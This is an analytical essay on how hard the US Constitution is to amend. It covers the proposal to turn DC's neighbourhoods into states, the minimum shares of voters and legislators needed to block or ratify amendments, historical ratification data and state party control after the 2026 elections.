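Republicans had political motives beyond the wartime emergency. *How Abraham Lincoln Rigged the Senate for Republicans*, an article on the progressive news site ThinkProgress, argues that they carved up Utah Territory so that its Mormons, who mostly supported Democrats, could not outvote Republicans in Nevada and Colorado.

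West Virginia became a state in 1863. Dividing Virginia required Virginia's consent, but Virginia had seceded. The National Constitution Center's *Interpretation & Debate* recounts that a breakaway pro-Union group declared itself the lawful government of Virginia and gave the consent. *Beyond States* (Green 2023) identifies the founding, the Civil War and Reconstruction as the periods when the constitutional rules of statehood were most malleable.

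### Turning 127 neighbourhoods into states

*Pack the Union* proposes admitting new states in order to amend the Constitution. Congress would first shrink the District of Columbia to the National Mall and the main federal buildings, then admit each of the 127 remaining neighbourhoods as a state, setting their borders and arranging elections. The District suits the plan because it lies outside every existing state and votes overwhelmingly Democratic, so a Democratic Congress could count on the new states' support.

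If the 127 neighbourhoods became states, there would be 177 states, and 133 of them could ratify an amendment. The neighbourhoods, with an average of about 5,500 people each, would need only six of the present states to join them. If those were Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota and Delaware, the ratifying states would hold about 1.6% of Americans. The other 44 states, with 98.4%, would be one short of the 45 needed to block. Any 45 neighbourhoods could also block an amendment, and the 45 smallest would hold less than 0.1% of Americans.

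The plan's main obstacle in Congress would be the House. The new states would elect 254 of the 354 senators, which is more than two-thirds. But if the House grew by one seat for each new state, to 562, an amendment would need 375 votes there, so the 127 new representatives would need the support of 248 of the existing 435. The author calculates that a Democratic majority as large as the one the party had when it last controlled the whole federal government would need at least 96 new states.

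Congress would use its new majorities to propose four amendments. The first three would move the Senate's powers to a body that represents people equally, enlarge the House and include the territories in it, and have the president elected by popular vote. The fourth would require the states that ratify future amendments to represent most of the population, partly to prevent a later Congress from using the same method.

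#### Legal objections

Opponents of statehood for the District argue that only a constitutional amendment could make it a state. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution Created the District of Columbia* argues a version of this, that the Constitution established what the District is and left Congress to decide only what it does. *Pack the Union* answers that the Constitution limits the District to ten miles square but sets no minimum size, and that Congress already shrank it in 1846, when it returned the land west of the Potomac to Virginia.

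Similarly, Maryland gave up the rest of the land for a seat of government, so some lawyers contend that a new state there would need Maryland's consent. The paper argues that Maryland kept no interest in the land and might consent anyway.

The Twenty-Third Amendment gives the District votes in the Electoral College. If the District's neighbourhoods became states, the few people still living in the federal district could control those votes, a problem Muller (2021) discusses in *Twenty-Third Amendment Problems Confronting District of Columbia Statehood*. Abolishing the Electoral College would solve this, but only after the new states had joined.

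The guarantee of equal votes in the Senate is harder to get around. The plan would leave every state with the same number of senators but take away the Senate's power to stop legislation, approve treaties or confirm judges. The author admits this is a "hyper-formalistic dodge". The law professor Douglas Linder, whom the author cites, thinks the guarantee allows amendments that reduce the Senate's powers unless their purpose is to reduce the influence of small states, which is plainly the purpose here.

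The author answers that no part of a democratic constitution should be beyond amendment. In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently protected slavery from federal interference. The author asks whether slavery would still be lawful if the states had ratified it. The example is a strong moral argument against permanent rules, but it does not show that a court would accept this way of avoiding one.

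#### Political objections

The best counterargument to the plan, in its author's view, is that it is a fraud, a "gimmick" that would let a crowd of tiny states control the government. The author replies that small states already have this kind of power, and that the country has changed its Constitution by dubious means before. After the Civil War, for example, Congress made southern states ratify amendments before readmitting their representatives.

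The plan and the present system share a principle but differ greatly in degree. A coalition with 40.3% of Americans can ratify an amendment now, and one with 1.6% could do so under the plan. The people of the 127 neighbourhoods would not really be deciding, either, because a party that controlled Congress and the presidency would have chosen them for their loyalty. A party could therefore meet a requirement intended to ensure wide agreement among the states by winning national elections by a good margin.

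Any party could use the method for any purpose. *A serious proposal to exploit the loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (2020), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, revisits a scheme that its author described in 2007 as an impractical way to turn the United States into a dictatorship.

The plan would also be hard to undo if it failed halfway. The new states would have to join before Congress could propose the amendments, and the coalition might break up or lose an election in between. The author expects the neighbourhoods to merge into one state once the amendments pass. But merging states requires the consent of their legislatures, so any of the 127 could refuse and keep its two senators indefinitely.

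## How few voters and legislators are needed inside the states

In a 2013 interview, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia said the one provision of the Constitution he would amend was the amendment provision. He had once calculated that "something like less than 2 percent of the population" could prevent an amendment. *Scalia and Ginsburg on Amending the Constitution* (Blackman, 2014) reprints the remark, which Scalia repeated the next year at the National Press Club. *A Constitution "hard, but not that hard" to change* (Coyle, 2024) reports that some people have questioned the calculation.

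According to a transcript from Wolf-PAC, a group that campaigns for a convention, Scalia told the Press Club audience that he based his figure on "a bare majority in the smallest states by population". Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* assumes he meant the whole population of the 13 smallest states, but they hold 4.4% of Americans, more than twice his figure. It also argues that there is little reason to expect those particular states to be the ones opposed.

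Half of 4.4% is 2.2%, still slightly above 2%, and half the blocking share has not been below 2% at any census since 1960. It does fall below 2% if only adults are counted. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026), in *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years*, estimates that the 13 smallest states have 12.0 million adults, and half of them make up 1.8% of all Americans. Scalia may have calculated something like this, but he did not say in either remark whom he counted.

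### A majority within a majority

Voters elect state legislators by district, so a faction can control a legislature with much less than half of a state's voters. Suppose a chamber has 100 districts with 1,000 voters each. A faction with 501 supporters in each of 51 districts wins the chamber with 25,551 of the 100,000 voters, even if nobody in the other 49 districts supports it. Such a *nested majority*, a majority of the voters in a majority of the districts, can be as small as about a quarter of all voters.

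Thirteen states can block an amendment, and a quarter of the people in the 13 smallest states make up 1.1% of Americans. Ratification takes 38 states. Half the people in each of the 38 smallest states make up 20.2% of Americans, and a quarter make up 10.1%.

Ratifying with 10.1% is harder than blocking with 1.1%, and not only because it takes more states. One chamber can block an amendment, but both must agree to ratify it, except in Nebraska, which has only one. The same quarter of the voters can win both chambers if the districts fit together, for example if every senate district consists of two house districts. If the boundaries cross, the faction needs more people. Rounding also raises the share needed in small chambers. A majority of Alaska's 20 senators is 11, or 55% of the districts, so a faction there needs about half the voters in 55% of the districts, or 27.5% of all voters.

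These figures assume that each state's districts have equal numbers of voters, that every contest has two candidates, and that everyone votes. If three candidates split the vote almost evenly, just over a third of the voters can win a district, and the blocking figure falls from 1.1% to about 0.7%. The figures also assume an improbable distribution of supporters, with bare majorities in half the districts and nobody in the rest. Supporters elsewhere, or beyond a bare majority, don't help a faction win more districts, so it would need more supporters in total.

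### Adults and actual voters

Each state's population includes children, who cannot vote, and many adults who do not. In the 2022 midterm elections, turnout in the 13 smallest states ranged from 35.5% in West Virginia to 60.8% in Maine, according to a map published by the Minnesota Secretary of State. Multiplying each state's rate by its adult population in 2025 gives about 5.8 million voters in the 13 smallest states and 51.7 million in the 38 smallest. The table gives the resulting minimums as shares of the whole US population.

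| Who counts | Block: half in each state | Block: half in half the districts | Ratify: half in each state | Ratify: half in half the districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.2% | 1.1% | 20.2% | 10.1% |
| Adults | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Voters at 2022 turnout | 0.8% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 3.8% |

The bottom row is slightly too high for 2022 turnout because the calculation applies rates for eligible voters to all adults. Eligible voters exclude non-citizens and people who cannot vote because of a felony conviction, according to UF Election Lab's *2026 General Election Turnout* (2026). However, turnout in 2022 was not especially high. Turnout in November 2026 was the second highest for a midterm since 1914, according to the Brennan Center analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (2026). West Virginia had the lowest turnout of any state in the preliminary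 estimates reported in Winger's *University of Florida Election Lab Posts Estimates of Turnout in Each State* (2026). Presidential elections attract more voters still. In West Virginia, 55.6% of eligible voters took part in 2024, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State, so a majority there required more than one and a half times as many people as in 2022.

Low turnout makes any electoral majority look small as a share of the whole population. By the same method, a majority of all voters nationwide in 2022 would be only 18.5% of Americans. The 13 smallest states have about 4.6% of the voters, close to their share of the population, so low turnout gives them no extra advantage over the rest of the country, although it does leave a faction with fewer people to persuade.

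However, a faction usually cannot win all the seats it needs in one election. Most state senators serve four-year terms, and often only half the seats are up for election at a time, according to the lobbying firm MultiState. A faction that starts with no senators would have to win every one of those seats just to hold half the chamber, so in practice it would need at least two elections.

### When legislators do not follow their voters

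The calculations so far assume that voters choose legislators for their position on the amendment and that the legislators vote accordingly. Suber calls a minority amendment "federalist" if inequality between states makes it possible, and "republican" if it depends on imperfect representation within states. "Republican" here refers to government by representatives, not the party.

If all 50 states had equal populations, a federalist minority amendment would be impossible, because any 38 states would hold 76% of the people in the states. A republican minority amendment would still be possible, because legislators could still vote against their constituents' wishes.

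Suber's republican category covers more than legislators who disobey their voters. Perfect representation, in his sense, requires unanimity, so a legislature that follows 51% of its voters still represents the other 49% imperfectly. If all states had equal populations, bare majorities in 38 of them would be only 38% of the people, and bare majorities in just over half of those states' legislative districts would be about 19%. Both would produce minority amendments even if every legislator kept every promise. Equal populations would remove the problem Suber considers most serious, but a minority could still win because of how votes add up within states.

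He thinks the republican danger is mathematically greater, since a few thousand legislators could defy everyone else in the country. In his view, though, politics restrains it, because legislators fear losing their seats and need their colleagues' cooperation later. A coalition of small states faces no such restraint, because its legislators could be doing what their own voters want.

Legislators can ratify an amendment that Congress had not yet proposed when they were last elected, so the next election may come too late to restrain them. Florida, Illinois and Tennessee tried to prevent this with constitutional provisions that required an election between Congress's proposal of an amendment and the legislature's vote on it. Courts struck down all three in the 1970s (Gehring 2016, *United States Constitutional Amendment Process*), for much the same reason that the US Supreme Court had rejected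 Ohio's referendum. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, went from proposal to ratification in 100 days in 1971.

Ratifying conventions can give voters a more direct say, depending on how a state chooses the delegates. If voters elect the delegates statewide, districts no longer matter and a faction needs about half the voters instead of a quarter. New Mexico law makes the legislators themselves the delegates, according to Gehring, so a convention there would leave the decision with the same people.

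### Counting the legislators

Critics of Article V have long tried to estimate how few legislators could amend the Constitution. Senator Henry Ashurst of Arizona warned in 1919 that 4,500 men "could Prussianize the Republic". Finis Garrett estimated in 1929 that the number could not be much below 4,000, but a year later Selden Bacon put it at 1,300. Suber, who collected these estimates, supposed in 1987 that it would take about 2,000 people, including members of Congress.

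*2025 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* (2025), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists the size of every chamber. By those sizes, if every state could ratify by a majority of all the members of each chamber, the 38 states that need the fewest legislators would need 2,430 in total. Four states require more than a majority, which raises the total to 2,464, a third of the country's 7,386 state legislators. Adding the 357 members of Congress needed to propose an amendment at full attendance brings the total to 2,821.

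Fewer legislators could ratify if some were absent. Wisconsin requires only a majority of a quorum, so if the quorum is a bare majority of each chamber, 35 legislators could ratify instead of 67. If every chamber worked this way, about 1,270 could ratify in 38 states. That is close to Bacon's 1,300, and he may have counted similarly. However, many states require a majority of all members.

Far fewer legislators could block an amendment, because they need to deny it a majority in only one chamber of each state. Half the members of the smaller chamber are enough, or fewer where ratification takes a supermajority. In the 13 states where blocking takes the fewest legislators, the total is 178.

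The next table shows how little these counts depend on a state's population.

| State | Population (millions) | Legislators needed to ratify | Legislators needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 0.6 | 48 | 16 |
| Alaska | 0.7 | 32 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | 1.4 | 214 | 12 |
| Nebraska | 2.0 | 25 | 25 |
| Kansas | 3.0 | 111 | 14 |
| Nevada | 3.3 | 33 | 11 |
| Pennsylvania | 13.1 | 128 | 25 |
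| Texas | 31.7 | 92 | 16 |
| California | 39.4 | 62 | 20 |

New Hampshire needs the most legislators to ratify and among the fewest to block, because it has 400 representatives but only 24 senators. Nevada, with 21 senators and 42 members in its lower house, needs few legislators to do either. California needs fewer legislators to ratify than Vermont, which needs 92.

The 13 states where the fewest legislators can block an amendment are Alaska, Delaware, Nevada, New Hampshire, Hawaii, Kansas, Utah, Arizona, Oregon, Vermont, Alabama, Texas and Wyoming. Together, these 13 states have 19% of Americans, and only six of them are among the 13 least populous. Blocking an amendment in them takes 178 legislators, compared with 223 in the 13 least populous states.

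The difference is even greater for ratification. The 38 states that need the fewest legislators, 2,464 in total, include Texas, California and Florida and hold 73% of Americans. The 38 least populous states hold 40.3% of Americans but would need 2,777 legislators. The minimums of 40.3% of Americans and 2,464 legislators therefore come from different groups of states, and no single group achieves both.

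The same number of votes can be harder to win in one state than in another. Sixteen senators can block ratification in either Texas or Wyoming, but each Texas senator represents about a million people, more than Wyoming's entire population. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,500.

Exactly half the votes in a state senate can also be one too few to block an amendment. In 1937, the Kansas Senate split 20 to 20 on the Child Labor Amendment, which would have let Congress regulate the work of people under 18. The lieutenant governor, who presided, broke the tie in favour of ratifying. The 20 opponents sued, but in *Coleman v. Miller* (1939) the US Supreme Court could not agree on whether it had the authority to decide if his vote was lawful, so the vote stood.

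### State rules that require more than a majority

Article V does not specify how large a vote a legislature needs to ratify. Gehring found in 2016 that Alabama and Illinois required three-fifths of the members of each chamber, Kansas required two-thirds, and Colorado required two-thirds only in its House. In Kansas, the two-thirds rule raises the number of legislators needed to ratify from 84 to 111 and lowers the number needed to block from 20 to 14.

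Illinois legislators challenged their state's three-fifths requirement for ratification after the Equal Rights Amendment fell short of it. In *Dyer v. Blair* (1975), a federal court upheld the chambers' right to require three-fifths. John Paul Stevens, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote that how a legislature decides whether to consent is "a matter for that body to determine for itself". According to a survey the court had, ratification took a majority of all elected members in 24 states and only a majority of those present and voting in 17.

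A state's voters cannot impose a threshold for ratifying amendments if each legislature sets its own. Kansans tried in 1974, when they put a two-thirds requirement into their state constitution. The Kansas Attorney General's *AGO 2019-10* (2019) concluded that this provision is not binding and only expresses what the people of Kansas would like their legislature to do. But both chambers had adopted the same requirement in their own rules, and the opinion holds that those rules do bind them.

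The opinion is advisory, though it follows the reasoning of *Hawke v. Smith*. If it is right, supermajority rules give opponents of an amendment only limited protection. A chamber that can set its own threshold can also replace it, so supporters who lack two-thirds in Kansas could try to change the rules first.

### Blocking without a vote

The 178 legislators would have to vote against ratification or withhold their votes, but often no vote takes place. A resolution must be on the agenda before a chamber can pass it, and in many states it must get through a committee first. In Kentucky, for example, Gehring reports that each chamber's rules send ratifying resolutions to a particular committee. If the committee never acts, or the chamber's leaders never schedule a vote, the state has not ratified. As MultiState explains, bills that have not passed when a legislature ends its session die,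 and supporters have to start again.

Five members of a nine-member committee could block an amendment in their state by refusing to release the resolution. If this happened in 13 states, 65 people could stop ratification. In the extreme case, 13 presiding officers, one in each state, could do it by keeping the resolution off the agenda.

Such small groups can block an amendment only while their colleagues let them, because a determined majority can usually replace a leader, change the rules or force a resolution out of committee. Thirteen presiding officers could hold back an amendment that most legislators cared little about, but probably not one that most of them strongly wanted. To be sure of blocking an amendment, opponents need enough votes to defeat the resolution on the floor, which brings the minimum back to 178.

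Under the usual seven-year limit, a block also has to last through three or four elections to any chamber whose members serve two-year terms. But legislators can block an amendment by never voting on it, which leaves them no recorded vote to defend at the next election.

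## Which states have in fact ratified and blocked together

States that together hold a minority of Americans have never ratified an amendment on their own, although they could have done so since at least 1850. Suber checked the 16 amendments from the Eleventh to the Twenty-Sixth by adding up the populations of the states that ratified each one. The states that have blocked amendments, or come close, also held far more people than the minimum needed to block one.

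### The people in the ratifying states

Suber's appendix, *The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment*, takes the order of ratification from the United States Code because authorities disagree about the dates and which act completes a ratification. It usually uses the last census before ratification and adds any states that had joined since. It measures each coalition when enough states had ratified, when the federal government proclaimed the result, and after the last late ratification. The first measure is the strictest because it leaves out states that ratified after the outcome was settled.

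The next table gives Suber's first and last measures. It also applies the same method to the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, using the official dates in the House of Representatives' annotated *Constitution of the United States* and the 1990 census counts in the Census Bureau's *Resident Population of the 50 States*.

| Amendment | Year | Share when enough states had ratified | Share of all states that ever ratified |
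|---|---|---|---|
| 11th (lawsuits against states) | 1795 | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| 12th (electing the president) | 1804 | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| 13th (abolition of slavery) | 1865 | 87.8% | 97.5% |
| 14th (citizenship, equal protection) | 1868 | 77.6% | 100% |
| 15th (race and the vote) | 1870 | 81.7% | 92.0% |
| 16th (income tax) | 1913 | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| 17th (direct election of senators) | 1913 | 81.3% | 83.1% |
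| 18th (Prohibition) | 1919 | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| 19th (women's suffrage) | 1920 | 81.2% | 98.1% |
| 20th (start of terms) | 1933 | 88.7% | 100% |
| 21st (repeal of Prohibition) | 1933 | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| 22nd (presidential term limit) | 1951 | 79.9% | 89.5% |
| 23rd (District's electoral votes) | 1961 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 24th (poll taxes) | 1964 | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| 25th (presidential disability) | 1967 | 70.3% | 96.1% |
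| 26th (voting age of 18) | 1971 | 86.1% | 92.1% |
| 27th (congressional pay) | 1992 | 59.8% | 84.5% |

If a state's population had nothing to do with how soon it ratified, the first three-fourths of the states to ratify would on average hold about three-fourths of the people. Across Suber's 16 amendments they held an average of 79.6%, so the larger states were, if anything, slightly quicker to ratify.

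The Eighteenth Amendment has the lowest share in Suber's count, 62.5%, but the true figure is higher. Suber lists Illinois and Indiana as taking no action, though both ratified in January 1919, two days before the amendment reached the threshold. Including them raises the share to about 68%, still the lowest of the 16. In a 1999 note, *Second Thoughts on Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments*, Suber warned that his tables probably contained errors because he had copied the census figures in pencil and used a hand calculator.

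A low share can result from large states ratifying late. When 38 states had ratified the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, Illinois, Texas, Ohio and Florida were among the 12 that had not. All four ratified it later, which helped raise the share to 96.1%.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, is the most extreme case. Of the first 38 states to ratify it, six had done so by 1791, Ohio did in 1873, Wyoming in 1978, and the other 30 between 1983 and 1992. When Michigan became the thirty-eighth, California, New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois had not ratified. Illinois did so five days later and California within two months, which suggests those two had been slow rather than opposed.

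*Twenty-seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution*, an archived encyclopedia article, reports that Kentucky ratified the amendment in 1792, in its first month of statehood. That would make Missouri the thirty-eighth state to ratify, instead of Michigan. The first 38 to ratify would then hold an even smaller share of the people in the states, 57.6%, which is still 17 percentage points above the minimum for 1990.

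### The states that have blocked amendments

Suber calls it a "superminority veto" when states with less than a quarter of the population block an amendment. He found none among the six proposals he counted as having passed Congress but failed in the states. His list leaves out a seventh, the 1978 proposal to give the District of Columbia full representation in Congress, but only 16 states ratified it. The list also includes the congressional pay amendment, which Suber described as defeated in 1987 but which became part of the Constitution in 1992.

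The Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) gives the best evidence about a block, because it had a deadline. By June 1982, 35 states had ratified it and 15 had not. The 15 held 28% of the people in the states by the 1970 census and 30% by the 1980 census, about seven times the minimum blocking share. If the votes of Idaho, Nebraska and Tennessee to withdraw their ratifications also count, the share on the 1980 figures rises to 33%. (Suber gives the remaining ratifiers 69.02% for that year, but his own population totals make it 66.98%.)

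In 1999 Suber admitted that he had been wrong to expect the ERA to show the small states' power. When he began his research in Illinois, during the last months of the campaign, he believed that three-quarters of Americans supported the amendment and that rural conservatives in thinly populated states had overruled them. He learned from the tables in Jane Mansbridge's book *Why We Lost the ERA* that no poll had ever shown 75% support. Illinois was also the largest of the states that refused to ratify.

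He still thought population explained part of the defeat, because most of the states that did not ratify were "lightly populated", but the census does not support even this. The 15 states averaged about 4.5 million people in 1980, the same as the average for all 50, and nine of them were among the 25 most populous. Of the 13 smallest states at the time, all but Nevada had ratified. Region mattered much more, since nine of the 15 had belonged to the Confederacy.

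The ERA could still have failed because of a superminority veto. If Illinois had ratified, the 36 ratifying states would have held just over 75% of the population but been two short of the 38 states required.

Southern states came close to blocking other amendments. When Tennessee completed the ratification of the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920, the 12 remaining states, most of them southern, had 18.8% of the population. If Tennessee had refused too, 13 states with 21% of the population would have delayed the amendment, though probably not for long, because Connecticut and Vermont ratified soon afterwards. In 1961, the 11 states that did not ratify the Twenty-Third Amendment were all southern. They had 24% of the population and were two states short of the 13 needed to block it.

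### Why the smallest states do not act together

To act as a coalition, the 13 smallest states would need to agree with one another on an issue and disagree with most of the country. Suber described the citizens of lightly populated states as disproportionately rural, western, white and middle class. He expected the small states' weight to help amendments that would require a balanced federal budget, permit school prayer or ban most abortions. Congress has not sent any of these to the states, so his prediction is untested.

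The description fits Wyoming and Montana much better than Rhode Island and Delaware, which are small but densely populated. Four of the 13 smallest states are in New England and three are on the Great Plains. Wyoming, West Virginia, North Dakota and Alaska depend heavily on coal, oil or gas, which Vermont, Rhode Island and Hawaii do not produce. An amendment on energy or federal land could easily divide the small states.

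They are also evenly divided by party. The table below shows which party controls each chamber after the November 2026 elections. It updates the pre-election figures in Stateside's *State Legislative Races Overview and Results* (2026) with the changes Mulvihill reported for the Associated Press in *Democrats flip Georgia state House* (2026).

| State, smallest first | Region | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
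| Wyoming | Mountain West | Republican | Republican |
| Vermont | New England | Democratic | Democratic |
| Alaska | Pacific | Coalition | Coalition |
| North Dakota | Great Plains | Republican | Republican |
| South Dakota | Great Plains | Republican | Republican |
| Delaware | Mid-Atlantic | Democratic | Democratic |
| Rhode Island | New England | Democratic | Democratic |
| Montana | Mountain West | Republican | Republican |
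| Maine | New England | Democratic | Democratic |
| New Hampshire | New England | Democratic | Democratic |
| Hawaii | Pacific | Democratic | Democratic |
| West Virginia | Appalachia | Republican | Republican |
| Nebraska | Great Plains | None | Republican |

Republicans and Democrats each control six of the 13 legislatures. The Republican states have 7.3 million people and the Democratic states have 7.1 million. Nebraska's single chamber is officially nonpartisan, but most of its members are Republicans. A coalition of Democrats and moderate Republicans will run Alaska's legislature, according to *GOP Lost Over 600 Legislative Seats* (Nichanian 2026), an analysis for the magazine Bolts.

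The even split is new, because Republicans held majorities in both chambers of New Hampshire's legislature until November 2026, when they lost more than half their seats there. That one election would have ended any block that depended on New Hampshire's Republicans.

The smallest states have a common interest when an amendment concerns their own power, for example in the Senate or under Article V. A coalition close to the minimum share of the population is easier to imagine for such an amendment.

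### What each party could block or ratify

A party can keep a state from ratifying an amendment if it controls at least one chamber of the legislature. Democrats now control both chambers in 24 states and Republicans in 22, counting Nebraska, according to the Fox News figures in Political Wire's *Democrats Flip State Legislatures* (2026). Georgia, North Carolina and Texas each have a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. Republicans have at least one chamber in 25 states and Democrats in 27, about twice as many as a party needs to block an amendment.

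| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| States where the party controls every chamber | 22 | 24 |
| Share of Americans in those states | 30.8% | 53.0% |
| States where it controls at least one chamber | 25 | 27 |
| Share of Americans in the 13 smallest of these | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Further states needed to ratify | 16 | 14 |

The Republican blocking share comes from Wyoming, North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, West Virginia, Nebraska, Idaho, Mississippi, Kansas, Arkansas, Iowa, Utah and Oklahoma. The Democratic blocking share comes from Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, New Mexico, Nevada, Connecticut, Oregon, Minnesota, Wisconsin and Colorado. The Republican share is about twice the theoretical minimum of 4.4%, and the Democratic share is about two and a half times that minimum. Both are still small because each party controls many states with small populations.

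Alaska could belong in either group. NCSL listed its legislature as Republican in 2025 because Republicans had more seats than Democrats in both chambers. Counting Alaska as Republican would lower the Republican blocking share to 7.6%. If the coalition sided with the Democrats instead, the Democratic blocking share would fall to 9.7%.

Even a very large electoral swing does not change these shares much. Democrats gained 594 legislative seats in November, by Nichanian's count, and took control of 12 chambers. (Mulvihill's list of the 12 mistakenly includes the Nevada Senate, which Democrats already held, instead of the Arizona Senate.) Before the election, the Republican blocking share was 7.8% and the Democratic share was 13.0%.

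Neither party is close to ratifying an amendment alone. Democrats would need 14 more states, and Republicans control at least one chamber in all of them except Alaska. Republicans were in a stronger position before the election, when they controlled 28 legislatures, but they were still ten short.

If each party added the smallest remaining states to those it fully controls until it had 38, the Democratic coalition would contain 61.7% of Americans and the Republican coalition 46.1%. The Republican coalition would have to include Vermont, Hawaii and Massachusetts, so it is politically very unlikely to form behind a Republican amendment.

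These figures are based on each party always voting together, but legislators can break with their party, and some majorities can survive far more defections than others. Going into the election, Republicans held 56 of 62 seats in Wyoming's House and 29 of 31 in its Senate. Democrats held only 74 seats to the Republicans' 72 in Maine's House, and had a one-seat majority in Minnesota's Senate. A faction trying to break a party's block would look for narrow majorities like these, but if the party controlled both chambers, the faction would have to win both.

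The assumption that states act along party lines is most plausible for an amendment that divides the parties nationally. Anyone relying on it would have expected many successful amendments to fail. Idaho, Connecticut, Texas and Minnesota were among the states that ratified the Twenty-Seventh Amendment between 1983 and 1992, and no single party controlled all the legislatures that approved it. For a similar amendment today, counting states by party control would greatly overestimate how many would refuse.

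### Whether the state totals measure popular support

All these shares are calculated as if everyone in a state agrees when its legislature ratifies. William Livingston, in *Federalism and Constitutional Change* (1956), defended this kind of count by arguing that the errors cancel out. Some people in ratifying states oppose the amendment, but some in the other states support it. If the two groups are the same size, the population of the ratifying states equals the number of people who support the amendment.

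For example, suppose the ratifying states hold 60% of the people and 30% of their residents oppose the amendment. Those opponents are 18% of the country. If 45% of the people in the other states support it, they are also 18% of the country, and national support is exactly 60%.

Suber does not rely on this argument, because the groups may not be equal in size. If opponents in the ratifying states outnumber supporters elsewhere, an amendment has less support than the state totals suggest. He adds that an amendment can pass with minority support even when those supporters outnumber those opponents. Suppose the 38 smallest states ratify with 55% of their residents in favour, and the 12 largest refuse with 45% in favour. Supporters in the large states far outnumber opponents in the small ones, but only 49% of people in the 50 states support the amendment.

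Ratification by the 38 smallest states would not prove that most Americans opposed the amendment. In the same example, if support in the 12 largest states were 47% instead of 45%, a slight majority of the country would favour it.

Cancellation is least likely in the cases that have actually occurred. When the ratifying states hold 80% of the people, national support can reach 80% only if at least 75% of people in those states support the amendment, even if everyone in the other states does. With 55% support in the ratifying states and 45% elsewhere, national support would be 53%. The average of 79.6% therefore probably overstates how popular past amendments were, unless support for them was overwhelming.

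Suber concludes that the adopted amendments must have been very popular "with the people or at least with their representatives". The claim about representatives is much safer than the claim about the people. The early totals also count people who had no say in choosing those representatives. The 1860 census figures he uses for the Thirteenth Amendment include nearly four million enslaved people, and most women could not vote until 1920.

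### How polarisation has made Article V harder to use

Several scholars argue that division between the parties has made amendments nearly impossible. An older analysis from the University of Virginia's Center for Politics estimated that each party could count on 18 to 22 legislatures. Even if a party matched the Democrats' recent high of 27 states and added Nebraska, it would have to win over opposition legislators in ten more, probably within two to four years. The Democrats' 24 states after the 2026 elections are slightly above the estimated range, but they do not change the conclusion.

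The constitutional scholar Richard Albert calls the result "constructive unamendability", meaning that a constitution can be amended in law but not in practice. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, he counts about 12,000 attempts to amend the Constitution, of which 27 succeeded. Fifteen of the 27 came in the first third of the Constitution's history, seven in the second and five in the last.

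Albert attributes this to partisan division, the growing number of states, Americans' reverence for the Constitution, and the habit of seeking constitutional change through courts, legislation and presidents instead. He also cites the law professor Vicki Jackson, who warns that the belief that amendment is impossible can be self-fulfilling, since people stop trying.

The rules alone cannot explain the change. The states ratified four amendments between 1913 and 1920, when ratification already took 36 of 48 states. At the time, observers worried that amending had become too easy, and members of Congress proposed making it harder. Polarisation is a more plausible explanation for the recent lack of amendments. However, the Amendments Project's *amendments and polarization* dates its effect to before the ERA's defeat in 1982, when the parties were less uniform than they are now.

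Legal scholars have also changed their minds about whether amendments are desirable. In *Springboard to Article V*, Codrington recalls that prominent liberals urged restraint in the 1990s, while recent writers tend to blame the country's problems on a Constitution that nobody can amend. He suggests that reformers start with state constitutions, which are easier to change. A successful "springboard amendment" in a state can give them a tested model and an organisation, and show that the public is receptive.

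In *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, David Pozen and Thomas Schmidt propose resolving ambiguities in Article V in favour of easier amendment, partly because its two supermajority requirements can be so undemocratic. They note that the Twenty-Seventh Amendment was accepted even though the Supreme Court had said in 1921 that ratification must come within a reasonable time. The Court had also called it "quite untenable" to think that the proposal, which was already pending then, could still be revived.

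Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified the Equal Rights Amendment between 2017 and 2020, long after its deadline. If their ratifications counted and other states' earlier withdrawals did not, 38 states would have ratified it, the number required. Those states hold 73.9% of the population of the 50 states on the 2025 estimates, close to the 76% that 38 states of average size would hold.

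## What it costs to win a state

The states with the fewest people are not necessarily the cheapest to win. The *price of a state* is what a faction must spend, in money or effort, to get the state to ratify an amendment or to keep it from ratifying. Each state therefore has two prices, and before anyone spends, one of them is zero because the legislature would ratify or refuse anyway. A faction can legally spend on advertising, lobbying, campaign donations and organising, but paying a legislator cash for a vote is a crime.

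Population is only one way to estimate what it costs to win a state. If a faction must spend the same amount per resident everywhere, winning the 13 smallest states, with 15.1 million people, costs about one-ninth as much as winning the 38 smallest, with 137.8 million. If every state costs the same, the ratio is 13 to 38, or about one-third. A campaign probably has both kinds of cost. If the fixed cost of working in a state equals the cost of persuading a million people, the ratio is about one-sixth. If the cost is proportional to the number of legislators a faction needs, 178 to block and 2,464 to ratify, the ratio is about one-fourteenth.

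Blocking an amendment requires winning over at most about a third as many voters as ratifying one, as long as refusing and ratifying require the same number in any given state. This is because the 13 states that require the fewest voters can't require more on average than the 38 that require the fewest. The fraction can be much lower. Each party controls at least one chamber in far more than 13 states, so a party united against an amendment can block it without winning over any more voters.

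The assumption about what each state costs to win also affects how many people live in the cheapest coalition. The minimum blocking share of 4.4% applies to that coalition only if the smallest states are also the cheapest. If a state's cost is unrelated to its population, the expected share is 26%, the same as for 13 states chosen at random.

### Why winning the bare minimum is not enough

Suppose ten units must decide on a change, and eight of them have to agree. If each must be paid to agree, at prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the eight cheapest cost 36 in total. If instead all ten would agree unpaid, and the same prices apply to refusing, the three refusals needed to block the change cost as little as 6, one-sixth of the cost of ratifying it.

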